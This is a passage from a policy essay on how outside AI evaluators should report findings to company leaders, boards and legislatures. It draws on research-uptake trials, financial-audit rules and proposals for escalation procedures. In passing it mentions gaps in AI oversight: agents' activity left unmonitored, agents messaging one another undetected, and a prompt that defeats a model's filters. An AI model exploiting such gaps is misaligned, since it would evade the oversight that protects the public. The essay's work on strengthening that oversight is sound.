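In a separate experiment, the same researchers tested information alone. They used a tablet to privately show 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, the results of trials of early-childhood programmes. On average the officials moved their beliefs substantially towards the results without talking to anyone, although about a quarter didn't move at all. But they paid too little attention to the size of the trials. One trial in Colombia had about 11 times as many participants as one in Jamaica, so under simple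 statistical assumptions it deserved about 11 times as much weight relative to the officials' earlier beliefs. They gave it 1.8 times as much. AI evaluators often report small trials. Explaining in person why 40 beginners aren't enough may make the decision maker's beliefs more accurate, even if it leads to less action.

### Researchers meet congressional staff

Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, came closer to testing contact itself. They randomly divided 96 offices in the US Congress into two groups. In one group, trained staff asked each office what it needed to know about child and family policy, matched it with a team of suitable researchers and arranged meetings. The other group got publicly available research materials. An earlier pilot had shown demand for this kind of help, with ten offices making 79 requests for briefs,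 speakers and analysis, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*.

In the following six months, the 96 offices introduced 405 bills about children and families, and 108 of them contained research language. The researchers report that 23% more of the offices in the contact group wrote at least one bill with research language. They had found no difference between the groups in the six months before the trial.

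"Research language" could mean a reference to a study, a statistical result or a call for more research. A bill can cite a study inaccurately, and the coders didn't check for that. In a survey, the contact group valued research 7% more highly than the other group as a way of understanding issues, but no more highly as a direct basis for policy. Similarly, a minister who talks to an AI evaluator could learn to talk knowledgeably about model safeguards and still make the same decisions as before.

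Most survey respondents were legislative assistants and other aides, and only a handful were senior staff such as chiefs of staff, so the researchers were mostly briefing intermediaries. The contact also came with an assessment of each office's needs, training for the researchers and material written to order. As with the Zimbabwe workshops, nobody can tell which part produced the effect. An office with a bill due next month might do just as well with a short, relevant document and no meeting.

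### Seventy-five emails

Written material alone can have some effect. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with American state legislators on health committees during the pandemic. Over about a year, 3,034 legislators were on a list to receive up to 75 emails with short research summaries, and another 1,016 got none. The first group published 24% more social media posts that used research language about Covid-19.

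The emails went out under the researchers' own names with an offer to answer questions, so legislators could contact them directly. But each mailing led to about two substantial exchanges, such as a meeting or a request to testify. That would be roughly 150 exchanges among more than 3,000 legislators, so most of the effect probably came from the text of the emails. The effect was on what legislators posted, which is weak evidence of how they voted.

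Scott and colleagues also cite an experiment whose outcome was closer to a decision. Legislators who got a non-partisan technical briefing on a bill were 60% more likely to support it. The effect is large, but it is desirable only if the bill deserved support.

In another email trial, *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) varied the content of messages to legislators. The effect of adding economic evidence and local figures depended on the legislator's party. An evaluator talking to a legislator can notice what interests that person and adjust, which a written summary can't do. This probably makes the legislator more likely to use the findings, but it can also lead the evaluator to tell each party a different story.

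### Cities that ignored their own trials

The North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which tests small changes to government letters and emails, has given American cities something close to a model direct briefing. It designed trials with city staff, analysed the results, wrote a report of a few pages and presented the findings to the people concerned, including city leaders. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up all 73 of the team's trials from 2015 to 2019 that met their criteria, covering 30 cities, to find out whether the cities were using the new versions of the letters and emails.

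Cities kept the new versions they had tested in 27% of cases. The trial results made little difference, as cities kept 30% of the versions that had done significantly better than the old approach and 25% of those that appeared to have done worse. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because 14 of the 15 city contacts whose memories the researchers could check recalled the results correctly.

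Whether the city had been sending a similar message before the trial mattered far more. Cities adopted the new version in 14 of 21 cases (67%) when they had, but in only 6 of 52 (12%) when the message was new. That gap is 55 percentage points, and academics and specialists had predicted 11. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it mainly to inertia. When a city already sends a letter, someone has the job of sending it and only needs to change the wording. Nobody has that job for a letter created for a trial once the trial ends, and cities that dropped such a letter usually sent nothing in its place.

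The study is about organisational habit, and because every city had contact with the evaluators, it can't show how many would have acted without that contact. The researchers also didn't randomise which messages were new, though the gap persisted when they compared trials within the same city. But the study is strong evidence that a decision maker can help design a test, hear the result from the people who ran it, understand it and still not act on it.

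The researchers also asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes. Priority from decision makers was among the top answers, and stronger evidence was near the bottom. This suggests that direct briefing in an AI company is useful for findings that no existing team is responsible for. If evaluators report that a filter misses some attacks, the team that maintains the filter can deal with it, and the chief executive may never need to hear of it. But if they find that the company can't detect its agents sending one another messages, someone has to create, staff and fund a monitoring system. That probably won't happen until a senior person assigns the job, so this finding is a better reason to ask for half an hour with the chief executive.

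Wei (2025), a researcher at the think tank RAND, gives similar advice in *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* to evaluators who want to influence governments. He tells them to test capabilities that policymakers will care about and can act on, and to connect each result to an existing power such as export controls. He accepts that these capabilities may be "not the most concerning in isolation". Policymakers will probably act more on the findings of an evaluator who follows this advice, but the evaluator should also tell them about the more serious dangers that no existing power covers.

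Decision makers can also act on a finding by testing less. Briscese and List, in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, studied how policymakers reacted to a large trial showing that a widely used programme didn't work. The policymakers lowered their opinion of the programme, as they should have, but also became less keen on experiments. A developer that gets bad news from an outside evaluator could likewise fix the problem and invite fewer evaluators next time.

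### What AI companies did about 179 findings

For AI, the most systematic evidence on uptake is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026). Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about leading models.

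They then narrowed these to 211 adverse findings that came from actual tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a safety hazard as defined in the developers' own published frameworks. Using those frameworks was sensible because a company can't easily complain that the researchers invented the standard. Of the 211 findings, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

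For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate public response. The company itself had to describe a particular step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and explicitly link it to the finding. They found no such response in 154 cases (86%). They could document some policy uptake by governments for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one of those cases involved binding action.

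A company fails the test if it fixes a problem quietly, or if it announces the fix without saying whose finding prompted it. The 86% of serious problems outsiders found that count as failures may therefore include some that companies fixed. A company may have a good reason to keep quiet, since describing a repair can help attackers find whatever the repair missed.

A company might change a model because of an outside test and leave almost no public trace of it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI's outside evaluators work under non-disclosure agreements before a release and need approval to publish what they learned in that period. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that developers' model reports vary in how they describe outsiders' involvement and often omit details.

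The share of significant findings that companies acted on could be much higher than 14%. If they quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, it would be 57%. The count also leaves out any problem that an evaluator reported privately and the company fixed before anyone published it. When the study came out, companies had had only about three months to respond to findings from August 2026.

An evaluation's effect can also be overestimated. A company can credit an evaluator for a change it had already planned, and a safeguard it announces may not work. Casper and his colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence of companies responding consistently in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. This lack of evidence is still a serious problem, because a regulator can't rely on a repair that nobody outside the company knows about, and evaluators who never hear what happened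 to their findings can't learn which ones were useful.

The figure for governments is harder to interpret because legislators rarely pass a law in response to one test result. A legislator who votes for compulsory audits after reading 20 reports may not cite any of them, and it would be difficult to tell which ones influenced the vote.

The Belfer Center study doesn't compare direct briefing with indirect reporting. Its main counts combine findings from evaluators who may have spent weeks with a developer's staff with findings from academics who may never have spoken to them. Sorting the 179 findings by how each reached the company would be misleading, because evaluators are more likely to ask for a meeting about an alarming problem, and a company that agrees to meet may be one that would have fixed the problem anyway.

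### An experiment that would compare the routes

A fair comparison needs random assignment, and there are too few chief executives of leading AI companies for that. An evaluation institute could start with legislators' offices. Every office would get the same written summary of a finding, prepared by an adviser who hadn't run the test. A third of the offices would get only the summary, a third would also meet the adviser for half an hour, and a third would instead meet the evaluator who ran the test for the same time. If offices acted on the finding more after meeting the evaluator than after meeting the adviser, the difference would show the value of hearing it first-hand. If both meetings worked equally well, and better than the summary alone, any well-informed person could give the briefing.

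A week later, each office would answer questions about the finding, including how uncertain it was. After six months, coders who didn't know which briefing an office had received would check what it had done. Some findings should be too weak to justify any action. If meeting the evaluator made offices act more on weak and strong findings alike, the evaluators would be persuading people without helping them judge the evidence.

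The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 14% of offices would act on a written summary and a first-hand briefing raised that to 28%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the institute would need about 130 offices in each group, or nearly 400 in all. Congress has 535 voting members, so most of their offices would have to take part. Studying accuracy would take fewer offices, since about 63 per group, or 190 in all, would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation in the scores.

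The institute should assign whole offices to a group, not individual findings, because an aide who has heard one result explained well will probably understand the next summary better. It should also leave out urgent findings, so that random assignment doesn't delay anyone from learning about a working attack. Even a clear result might not apply to a chief executive, who knows more about the model than a legislator's aide does and has far more to lose from delaying it.

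## How can direct briefing be combined with outside checks?

A decision maker can hear directly from the evaluator and also from someone who has checked the evaluator's work. Auditors of American listed companies have worked roughly this way since 2002. They report straight to a few of the company's directors, under rules on what they must raise and what happens if nobody acts on it.

### Auditors and audit committees

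Managers prepare a company's accounts and the auditor checks them. In many companies, managers also used to choose the auditor, which gave the auditor a reason not to annoy them. Congress changed this after the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. Under *Title 15, § 78j–1* of the U.S. Code, the auditor reports directly to the audit committee, a group of directors who can't take consulting fees from the company or have other ties to it. The committee hires the auditor, sets its pay and settles its disputes with management. The company has to pay for all this and for any advisers the committee wants.

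PCAOB's *AS 1301* (2012), a standard from the body that oversees American auditors, requires auditors to tell a company's audit committee about significant disagreements with management, even those since settled. They must also report serious difficulties with the audit, such as delays, restrictions or too little time. AI evaluators often have similar difficulties to report. Apollo Research and Britain's AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). A director who heard only that two outside groups had tested the model would probably have assumed the testing was more thorough.

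The auditor must also speak up if management's estimates are each reasonable but seem biased when taken together. An AI developer could make ten defensible judgement calls in a risk report that all lower the estimated risk. An evaluator might have no good objection to any one of them, but the directors should still hear about the pattern.

Managers may present some of these matters themselves, but the auditor must then take part in the discussion, confirm to the committee that the managers' account was adequate, and add anything they left out. A head of safety could likewise present test results to the board, with the evaluator there to do the same.

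Committees also meet the auditor without any managers present. In 2002 the New York Stock Exchange proposed requiring separate sessions with management, the outside auditor and the internal auditors, the Journal of Accountancy reported. KPMG (2016), a large audit firm, says these sessions let auditors speak candidly and let directors ask about things the formal meeting didn't cover. KPMG's *Private session with the auditor* (2018) suggests questions about managers' attitudes, staffing and working relationships. Directors of an AI company could ask an evaluator whether anyone had discouraged a test, or which requests for access the company had refused. Holding these sessions on a regular schedule helps, because an evaluator's request for a special one would look like an accusation.

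Privacy makes it harder to keep a record. In *Survey Results*, a small and fairly old poll, 68 of 79 respondents said that every employee leaves the audit committee's private session, including the corporate secretary, who might otherwise take minutes. Auditors still have to document the required communications, spoken or written, in their own files.

When an auditor suspects an illegal act, the law requires it to inform management and make sure the audit committee knows. If the act has a material effect on the accounts, nobody has corrected it in good time, and the failure to correct it is serious enough that the auditor expects to depart from its standard report or resign, the auditor must report to the full board. The company then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and to send the auditor a copy of the notice.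 If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor must give the SEC its own report within one more business day, even if it resigns. Private parties can't sue the auditor over the contents of that report.

So a company can't end the matter by ignoring it. But the rules don't guarantee good conversations. PCAOB's *Audit Focus* says that inspectors still find "a large number of deficiencies" in what auditors tell audit committees. The PCAOB found that auditors at smaller companies commonly failed to make some required communications at all. Other committees go beyond the minimum. About 63% of the committees the PCAOB interviewed had held extra discussions with their auditors about how accounting standards applied to them, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Shares Insights From Chats With Audit Committee Chairs*.

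### An escalation ladder for AI evaluators

METR's first embedded assessment, at Anthropic, seems to have had no such sequence. Anthropic was willing to act, and took less than 24 hours to fix a bug that had left some of its AI agents' activity unmonitored. But as Charnock and colleagues point out in their September 2026 paper on embedded assessments, METR's public report describes no procedure in case Anthropic had refused.

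Charnock and colleagues propose three steps for reporting findings. Evaluators would first give all their findings to a named senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who would be accountable for the company's response. Because that person may want to play down a finding or lack the authority to act on it, serious or unresolved concerns would go on to the board or another oversight body. If that also failed, evaluators would take the most serious cases to a government body in a largely unredacted report. Charnock and colleagues recommend the first two steps now but would add the third as the practice matures, because companies may refuse to host evaluators who can report them.

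Evaluators would also publish a detailed report at least every quarter, including any recommendations the company hadn't yet dealt with. The company could ask for redactions of sensitive information but couldn't remove a finding for being unflattering, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. These terms are stricter than those OpenAI accepted for the Hugging Face investigation, which let it redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. The company would publish its own response, saying which recommendations it would adopt and when, and why it was declining the rest. If companies had followed these practices since 2023, the Belfer Center's researchers could have found out much more easily what happened to their 179 findings.

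Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they don't say what makes a concern serious enough to move up the ladder. Evaluators on a short visit may also leave before they learn that nobody fixed the problem.

A January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues is closer to financial auditing. Auditors would send the full report to the board and relevant executives from the start, and in some cases to regulators. They would state their level of assurance on a four-level scale, and the report's conclusions would lapse when the model or its safeguards changed enough to undermine them. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it was fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions. The summary is the weak point. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" might have passed a fairness check because it was literally true, so a public report in the evaluator's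 own words is safer.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of 18 September 2026, goes furthest on direct contact. Its more than 100 signatories want companies to allow evaluators "prompt and unfiltered communication" with boards. They also want several evaluation organisations in each company, free to report where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff, and funding that continues after an unwelcome result.

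None of the three proposals stops an evaluator from hoping to be invited back. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes this complaint about AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, and adds that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs and pending offers. In its letter, the forum calls for far more work beyond the standard. Rotation, cooling-off periods, and a second reviewer who doesn't need the same company's goodwill would help.

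### Objections from the companies

Evaluators who work for several developers could accidentally reveal one company's secrets to another, as Charnock and colleagues noted in January. Companies can limit this risk by supervising evaluators and giving them accounts that expire automatically, though heavy supervision makes it harder for evaluators to follow up odd results. Most of the risk comes from the evaluation itself. A board briefing adds only a few listeners, who are already entitled to the company's secrets.

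The legal worry is harder to answer. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could also demand an evaluator's briefing, which would show that the directors knew of the danger. Contracts can require evaluators to warn the company of any such demand and to ask the court for confidential treatment. A "safe harbour", a promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within agreed limits, protects the evaluators but not the company. Charnock and colleagues say that developers will largely have to accept this risk, since finding impropriety is part of the purpose. They concede that voluntary schemes expose the companies that take part and shield those that don't, which is a good argument for requiring every leading developer to take part.

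Hosting evaluators also takes engineers, lawyers and managers away from other work, though standard contracts and a single liaison would save some of that time. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so preventing one such incident could make up for the time and money spent on many briefings. But nobody knows how many incidents briefings would prevent.

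Boards are busy too, and audit committees already face an "ever-increasing number" of issues, according to Tapestry Networks' *Audit chairs share practical guidance for running effective meetings*. Presenting ten findings at 15 minutes each would take two and a half hours of a board meeting. Directors should therefore hear in person only about the disputed or most serious findings and get the rest on paper. The committee members in Tapestry Networks' *Audit committee leadership practices* (2024) liked short papers with clear headlines, summary pages and the details in an appendix.

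A company can also refuse access, or agree to less than it promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI did the latter with its pilot. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This works only if a customer, insurer or regulator cares about the auditor's opinion. Governments could refuse to buy AI services from unaudited companies, but some developers have no government customers, so a law may be needed. It would have to be drafted carefully. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

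### One finding from start to finish

The invented trial of 80 beginners shows how such an arrangement could work. Suppose the evaluators are embedded at a developer that plans to release the model in 20 working days. Before the trial, they and the company agreed that the company would need stronger filters if the model raised beginners' success rate by 10 percentage points or more. The lead evaluator signs this page:

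> This briefing is for the decision on whether to release the model next month with its present filters. We tested the version you plan to release. Twelve of 40 beginners completed our laboratory task with the model's help, compared with six of 40 without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3 to 33 percentage points, so we can't tell no effect from a large one, or say whether the true difference is above or below the 10 points we agreed on. The trial was this small because we asked for 20 working days and got 12. We think the model probably gives beginners some help, but a larger trial that found little or no difference would change our minds. The task stands in for only one part of a dangerous procedure, so success doesn't mean that someone could carry out an attack. We didn't test people with laboratory training. We take no money from the company but depend on it for access,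 and one of us worked here until two years ago.

The page covers most of what ISED asks evaluators to disclose, including the purpose, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. The methods and exact model settings go in an appendix. The page contains no recommendation, and only the evaluator may edit it. The company can point out factual errors, and the evaluator decides whether to correct them.

The second reviewer comes from another organisation and looks at the data before reading the evaluator's judgement. The original markers knew who had used the model, so the reviewer re-marks all 80 attempts without this information, and fails one of the 12. The result is now 11 of 40 against 6 of 40, a difference of 12.5 points with an interval from about −5 to 30. The reviewer notes that the trial is still too small to settle the question and that "probably" is a little strong, and adds that a new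 trial with about 120 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one the evaluators first reported.

A policy adviser in the chief executive's office writes a separate page listing four options: release the model as planned, spend two weeks adding a stronger filter, release it only to vetted laboratories, or wait eight weeks for the larger trial. The adviser recommends the filter, because a two-week delay matters little if the danger is real, and says that this is a view about acceptable risk and not a result of the trial. The adviser attaches the evaluator's page instead of summarising it.

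The chief executive then meets all three and asks whether the new filter would have stopped the 12 people who succeeded. The answer is in neither page, but the evaluator has the transcripts. She checks them that afternoon and finds that the filter would have blocked an answer that seven of the 12 had used. She adds that some of the seven might have succeeded anyway. The question matters more to the decision than anything in the adviser's page, and answering it without the evaluator might have taken a week.

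| Working day | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lead evaluator | Send the signed page to the senior safety employee, the chief executive and the chair of the board's safety committee at the same time |
| 3 | Company staff | Report any factual errors in writing |
| 5 | Second reviewer | Send a signed note to the same people |
| 6 | Policy adviser | Send the options and a recommendation |
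| 7 | Chief executive | Meet the evaluator, the reviewer and the adviser |
| 10 | Chief executive | Decide in writing, with reasons |
| 12 | Lead evaluator | Accept that the decision describes the finding fairly, or take it to the safety committee |
| 15 | Safety committee | Hear the evaluator, partly without executives present |
| 18 | Safety committee | Answer in writing |
| End of quarter | Evaluator and company | Publish the report and the company's response |

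The company keeps a record containing the three documents, any corrections, the answers given at the meeting and the written decisions. If the evaluator gave a personal opinion on the release, the record labels it as one. It lists the topics of the private session but not who complained about whom.

The company can't release the model until the required written answers exist, because deadlines mean little unless missing them has consequences. The evaluator can go to the committee if the chief executive doesn't answer, misdescribes the finding or breaks the company's own framework. She can't go just because she would have chosen differently, or she would soon be arguing about policy at every board meeting. If the chief executive picks the filter and describes the trial correctly, the matter ends on day 12 and the directors need only read the pages. This finding wouldn't go to the government,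 because the evidence is too weak. It might if a larger trial showed a clear rise above 10 points and the board still let the company release the model without stronger filters.

Nobody has tried this exact arrangement. Its main weakness is that, without a law, the board could suspend the rules whenever a launch was urgent. The evaluators could still report the suspension publicly at the end of the quarter, but that might be after the release.

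### Secrets, emergencies and legislatures

Suppose the laboratory task came from a classified list of weapons procedures. The task would be secret, but the result, "12 of 40 against 6 of 40", might not be. In line with ISED's guide, the evaluator could write one version for people with security clearance and another that omits the task but keeps the numbers and the uncertainty. If only one director had clearance, that director would hear the full briefing and tell the others whether the missing details changed the conclusions. The full version would also go immediately to the responsible government body. A second reviewer matters even more in this case because so few people can spot a mistake, and the best candidate may work for an allied country's AI institute. The public report would include a notice that a finding was omitted and a date for reconsidering the secrecy.

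In an emergency, the checks come after the first response. Suppose the evaluators find a simple prompt that defeats the filters on a model the company has already released. They phone the senior safety employee and the committee chair within the hour, and the company switches off the affected feature. PCAOB rules similarly let an auditor tell only the audit committee's chair about an urgent matter, as long as the rest of the committee hears before the auditor issues its report. The evaluator sends the signed page within a day, and the second reviewer tries to reproduce the attack within two days. The feature stays off until the chief executive decides in writing what to do, which must happen within five working days. If people outside the company are in immediate danger, the evaluator calls the government at the same time as the company. The trial of 80 beginners wouldn't justify this emergency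 procedure, because in that case nobody outside the company can use the model yet, so ten days of checking makes no one less safe.

A legislature has no chief executive who can be required to respond, and its members can choose which experts to invite. So the evaluator's page should go to every member of the relevant committee on the same day, with the second reviewer's note and the developer's response attached. A non-partisan research office, such as the Congressional Research Service, could set out the options for a law in place of the policy adviser. The evaluator would answer questions at a session open to all the members, then send them all written answers. The committee would address its own conclusions to a minister or an agency and set a date for the reply. By convention, British government departments normally reply to a parliamentary committee's report within two months. A reply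 in that time would come too late to affect a model released next month, but soon enough for a bill on how companies should test later models.
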